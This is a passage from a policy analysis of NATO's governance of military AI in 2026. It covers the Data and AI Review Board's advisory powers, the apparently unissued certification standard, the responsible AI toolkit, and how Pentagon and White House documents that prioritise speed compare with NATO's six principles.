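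The best published results come from other organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency and its emergency response team used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, Zorz reports, but this does not show how many flaws the models missed. Finding flaws is also a favourable case for the reliability principle, because the use is narrow and a specialist can check each result.

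The agents that participants built in November's Crossed Swords exercise are a harder case. About 250 people from more than 40 countries took part in Tallinn (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*). They trained for offensive cyber operations alongside physical ones (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reports that operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help. The organisers emphasised keeping people in charge.

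An exercise is a sensible place to try such agents, because a mistake does not damage a real network. Their use there is not evidence that NATO uses them in operations. The organiser, the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, has NATO's accreditation but is outside its command structure, and the centre's sponsoring countries fund it. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, December 2026) describes a more defensive use, in which NATO looks for weaknesses in its own systems with AI.

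### Who gets the models

Washington has considerable control over which Allies can use the most capable American models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, used Politico's reporting to describe European frustration before the Ankara summit in July. The dispute centred on Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. At first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate it.

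US policy then changed direction more than once. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile widened Allies' access through its Project Glasswing. By November, national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland also had access to OpenAI's Daybreak. Access had improved since the spring, but it still depended on American companies and the US government's permission.

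NCIA's arrangement with OpenAI covers only NATO's core institutions, so an Ally that wants such a model for its own forces has to make its own arrangements. The supplier problem extends beyond AI. The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026) reports that officials at a NATO conference in Izmir wanted AI that was secure and deployed at scale, at a time when armed forces depend on private firms. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026), CDT's head, Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, spoke at another conference in November about the need to withstand disruption.

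American policy on responsible use may also be moving away from NATO's. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian defence think tank, argues that competition with China has led Washington to drop many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. It cites a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military adoption of frontier AI, and a new Pentagon strategy that puts speed first. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the shared principles. If ICDS is right, they will have to check this themselves. But the United States has not blocked the principles at NATO. The Digital Strategy, which dates from a year into President Trump's second term, still cites them.

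### Rules that slow adoption

Some senior NATO officers think the Alliance's own rules are now a larger obstacle to adopting AI than the technology. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, has complained that security rules hold AI back, according to second-hand accounts of an interview. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2025) quotes him on the need for speed in material about moving NATO's networks, including the classified ones, to the cloud and adding AI tools: "Russia is learning fast and we need to learn even faster."

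Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who directs NATO's intelligence policy, has complained that allies share commercial intelligence data through exceptions and workarounds, according to Defense News' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026). Lynch wants new rules on data use, classification, contracts and release to other countries. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), he said that an intelligence advantage from AI depends more on governance than on additional capability.

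Cloud services have similar problems. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) called the compliance burden "incredibly high" and said that NATO countries disagree about what makes a cloud "sovereign". Those disagreements delay purchases and lead countries to invest in separate systems.

Lynch wants better rules, which need not mean fewer checks. The Digital Strategy calls for "necessary adaptation" of the processes by which NATO approves systems for operational and classified use, which could include both. Some changes could be safe, such as accepting another Ally's approval instead of repeating the work. But AI also creates new reasons for caution. AIDA draws on files at several levels of classification, so a fault in its access controls could put secret material into an answer for someone not cleared to read it.

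## The Review Board and the limits of its authority

In mid-2022 NATO had six principles for military AI but no body to apply them. Nikos Loutas, then its head of data and AI policy, told a London conference that NATO was considering "a specific board or committee" to examine how individual projects applied the principles, according to TechInformed's *NATO future conflicts may be won or lost by AI*. Defence ministers agreed to establish the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board that October. NATO announced that the Board would "govern" responsible AI across the NATO Enterprise, but its founding text gives it mainly advisory powers.

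### Members and tasks

Under the founding text published by NATO, each Ally nominates one member. Nominees may come from government, universities, companies or civil society, with expertise in fields from computer science to law and philosophy. Allies do not have to nominate outsiders, so the Board could consist mostly of officials. According to NATO (2023), the members in February 2023 included lawyers, engineers, ethicists and military personnel, along with NATO's own experts.

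The Board has three functions. It produces toolkits of practical aids, such as checklists and templates, for the Enterprise and any Ally that wants them. It guides NATO's own bodies in applying the principles. It also shares what it learns with the Allies, who may use it at home "on a voluntary basis".

The Board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This wording allows necessary barriers, but NATO does not say how to tell which ones are necessary. If the Board recommended a winter of trials for software that recognises vehicles in snow, a cautious engineer would call the delay necessary, but a commander who needed the software by December might disagree.

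### Self-assessment, certification and audit

The compliance procedure for NATO's own bodies has two steps. First, the people in charge of an AI project periodically assess it against the six principles. NATO does not specify how often they must do this, who reads the result, or what happens if the project falls short. Second, NATO bodies "will ensure compliance" with the Responsible AI certification standard, but only "once issued". This wording is firmer than the Digital Strategy's "shall strive". Allies can choose whether to use the standard and the toolkits.

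These steps cover only some of the ways to check an AI system. Take a program that finds ships in satellite images:

- In a *self-assessment*, the project team answers questions about its own work. This is cheap and draws on the people who know the program best, but they also have the most reason to be generous.
- To *certify a process*, an assessor confirms that the organisation follows set steps, such as writing down the use case, keeping records and testing each release. An organisation could follow every step and still produce a program that misses a third of the ships.
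- To *certify a product*, an assessor tests one version of the program against a pass mark. The result may not hold for the next version.
- In an *independent audit*, people who do not answer to the project's managers examine the records or the program itself and report whether the team's claims are true.

The founding text provides for self-assessment and for a "process standard" against which processes could be certified, but it does not specify who would issue the certificates. It does not provide for product certification or independent audit. Under the 2024 revision, product testing would take place at test centres. The International Board of Auditors for NATO, which independently audits NATO's finances and performance, could in principle examine an AI project, but the Review Board's procedure does not depend on it.

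The founding text also does not let the Board stop a project. That decision stays with the command or agency in charge, and ultimately with the Allies, who control the money. Loutas has described the Board as setting limits as well as giving guidance, according to Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. Because the Board has no veto, those limits are advisory unless someone with authority over the project adopts them.

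The United States has a stronger check for some weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires reviews before development and again before fielding (Johnson and Hanna 2024, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*). Senior officials can refuse approval at either point.

One reason to keep NATO's Board advisory is that the Allies might not want national nominees, some from outside government, to decide which systems a commander can use. Another is that project teams may admit problems more readily to an adviser than to an inspector. The drawback is that a team under pressure to deliver judges its own compliance, and the founding text does not require anyone who rejects the Board's advice to explain why.

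### What became of the certification standard

The standard was the Board's first task. At the first meeting, on 7 February 2023, NATO announced that it was due by the end of the year. It would cover data projects as well as AI and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. NATO also wanted it to help industry, which would have extended its influence well beyond the Enterprise.

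The public record does not show whether NATO finished, issued or used the standard. In May 2024, almost five months after the deadline, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024) described the Board's role as turning the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits. Nguyen, an adviser in IHC, listed NATO's digital transformation and quantum strategies among the milestones of 2023, but not the certification standard. Two months later, NATO promised "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" in its revised AI strategy, but did not name the Board or its standard.

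The evidence from 2026 is no clearer. A slide in Gustave (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, lists a "Certification Standards Framework" as part of NATO's responsible AI policy. As chief data officer at NATO's military headquarters in Europe, Gustave is well placed to know, but the slide does not indicate whether the framework is finished. *Encoded Bias*, McDermid's commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, treats the framework as still under development. It also mentions a 2026 paper from NATO's Science and Technology Organization that proposes a way to assess systems against the principles. The researchers could be proposing a method because NATO lacks one, or because they want to improve on an internal one.

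The best evidence that NATO has not published a certification standard is its own timeline of technology policy. NATO updated the page on 9 November 2026 and still calls the Board the "focal point" for responsible AI, but the last entry about the Board is the February 2023 meeting. The timeline lists a web portal and a pilot product catalogue, so it would probably also list a public certification standard. An internal or classified one might not appear.

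If NATO never issued the standard, the second step of the procedure has never begun, though NATO bodies must still follow the principles and assess their own projects. NATO bought Maven almost 15 months after the standard was due, and outsiders cannot tell whether the standard played any part in the purchase.

### The toolkit that does exist

At least one toolkit exists, a NATO version of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, which Johnson and Hanna listed in February 2024 as already developed. That autumn, Matthew Johnson, who led the Pentagon's responsible AI team, said the Pentagon and NATO had "co-developed" it and matched it to NATO's principles, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. The NATO version is not public. Toolkits are one of the Review Board's functions, but Johnson did not mention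 the Board.

The American original is public and gives an idea of how the NATO version might work. It is an interactive checklist for the team running a project. The team rates each risk by its likelihood and consequences, then works through six groups of activities to identify problems. It records each problem as a "statement of concern" and tracks it for the life of the project. To find ways to deal with the problems, the team can use a database of more than 70 tools and methods.

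For the ship-finding program, a statement of concern might be that the training images include few small boats in rough seas. The team would name someone to collect more images, then record the results of a new test. If a later commander asked why the program was safe to use in winter, the record would show what the team had checked. But the toolkit is a self-assessment, so its value depends on whether the team notices the problem and reports it honestly.

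Johnson also hoped it would save Allies work. If two countries certify AI models through similar processes, one may be able to accept the other's approval without repeating the process. This is probably the best practical incentive for governments to adopt common methods voluntarily. The incentive works only if governments trust each other's assessments, which is harder when nobody independent has checked them.

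### Signs of national uptake

There is little public evidence that Allies use the Board's products. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a useful test because it covers responsible AI across all of British defence. It does not mention NATO, the Board or the Board's toolkits, although it refers to drawing on "allied expertise".

Britain has built its own system instead. The Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles in 2022 and detailed rules, known as JSP 936, in 2024. Seventeen organisations, including the army, navy and air force, have each named a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers submit annual statements, which they must support with auditable evidence. Novel, contentious or higher-risk uses may need approval from very senior officials or ministers, who therefore have an authority that NATO's Board lacks.

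The system also has weaknesses. The ministry calls its progress "formative", and in their statements all the officers identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge. The officers do not test or certify AI systems themselves. "Auditable" means only that someone could check the evidence, and the ministry does not report any independent check.

Britain's silence about the Board does not breach NATO's principles. NATO always allowed for national rules, and Loutas described the principles in 2022 as "complementary" to them. A country can follow all six without using a NATO toolkit, and could still field a poor system if it used one. Uptake of the toolkit is therefore a poor measure of compliance, though it does indicate whether the Board is producing the "common baseline" that NATO wanted.

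The NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) includes responsible development and deployment among the fund's key considerations when it invests. This is weaker evidence of the Board's influence because the wording fits the principles but is too general to credit to the Board.

### A change of policy in Washington

The United States is the hardest case for a voluntary system. It has the Alliance's most powerful armed forces, and it supplied much of the wording of the principles and the original version of the toolkit. In 2026 the US government issued two documents that put more weight on speed.

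The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, issued the first on 9 January. In this strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". He wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot forbid lawful military applications. Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification.

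The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The NATO Board, by contrast, cannot impose any requirement on the United States. The waiver power should not affect the principle of lawfulness, because a department cannot waive the country's laws or treaties. But the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive a rule on record-keeping or explainability that exists only in department policy.

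Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Troops with models that are months or years old could face an enemy with better ones. Newer models may also be more robust, so a long approval process can keep a worse system in service. Operators who try a tool early can report faults within days. Even Johnson and Hanna, who worked on responsible AI as officials under President Biden, accepted part of this argument in slides that list risks from failing to innovate fast enough.

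The argument is weaker where faults are hard to notice or mistakes are irreversible, as in targeting. Fast feedback cannot help people already killed by a mistaken strike. The progress metrics Hegseth orders cover deployment speed, cycle times, use and effects on missions, but none specifically measures errors or harm to civilians.

President Trump issued the second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. In it, he blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff without delay. One of his reasons for adoption is that it would allow precise operations that reduce harm to civilians. But he also demands rigorous testing and gives agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for it. The two documents overlap unevenly with NATO's principles.

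| NATO principle | Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Contracts must allow "any lawful use" | AI must operate in accordance with applicable law |
| Responsibility and accountability | Each leading project has a single accountable leader | Commanders and agency heads answer for civil liberties and related duties |
| Explainability and traceability | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |
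| Reliability | Seeks to remove "blockers" in testing and certification | AI must be reliable and robust, with rigorous testing |
| Governability | No direct equivalent | AI must be "controllable", so that users can monitor and correct it |
| Bias mitigation | Rejects ideological "tuning" of models | Bars AI that embeds "ideological bias" |

The largest differences are in explainability and bias. NATO's concern about bias includes gender and ethnicity, while the American documents concentrate on ideology. Neither specifically calls for testing whether a targeting aid misidentifies women or a particular ethnic group more often, though neither forbids such a test, which would also be a test of accuracy.

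Trump also ordered that Directive 3000.09, the policy that requires reviews of autonomous weapons, be updated within 90 days. After the memorandum came out, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department has since issued it, or whether the reviews will remain as strict.

Critics doubt the memorandum's safeguards. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. In an ICDS brief, Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder argue that Washington has dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. They describe a cultural gap in which the United States rejects regulatory constraints for the sake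 of speed, while Europe concentrates on integrating AI safely, transparently and accountably.

The Pentagon strategy supports their argument well. NSPM-11 supports it less, because its requirements for testing and control are close to NATO's principles of reliability and governability. The three authors also want European Allies to deploy military AI faster. They disagree with Washington mainly about which safeguards to keep as deployment speeds up.

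Neither document mentions NATO or renounces its principles. Neither explicitly repeals the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, although Hegseth has ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, has changed the name of its checklist from the Responsible AI Toolkit to the AI Assurance Toolkit. CDAO no longer mentions "ethical considerations" when describing the risks the checklist helps to find, but still presents the checklist as a way to follow the department's AI Ethical Principles. The strategy has classified annexes, and Trump ordered one for the memorandum, so the public texts may not be the whole policy.

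The Review Board can give the Allies a place to discuss the change, but it cannot make American forces complete a self-assessment or share test results. Washington had no need to renounce the principles, because it faces no penalty for neglecting them. Since it has not renounced them, a later administration can easily return to them without new negotiations. Washington might have formally withdrawn from a binding agreement, if it had signed one at all.

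This flexibility has drawbacks for the other Allies, but they have some influence as customers and partners. A government can demand test results before it buys an American system or connects one to its own network, and can refuse to go ahead if the results are unsatisfactory. Refusing would be difficult for a small country whose defence depends on American equipment.
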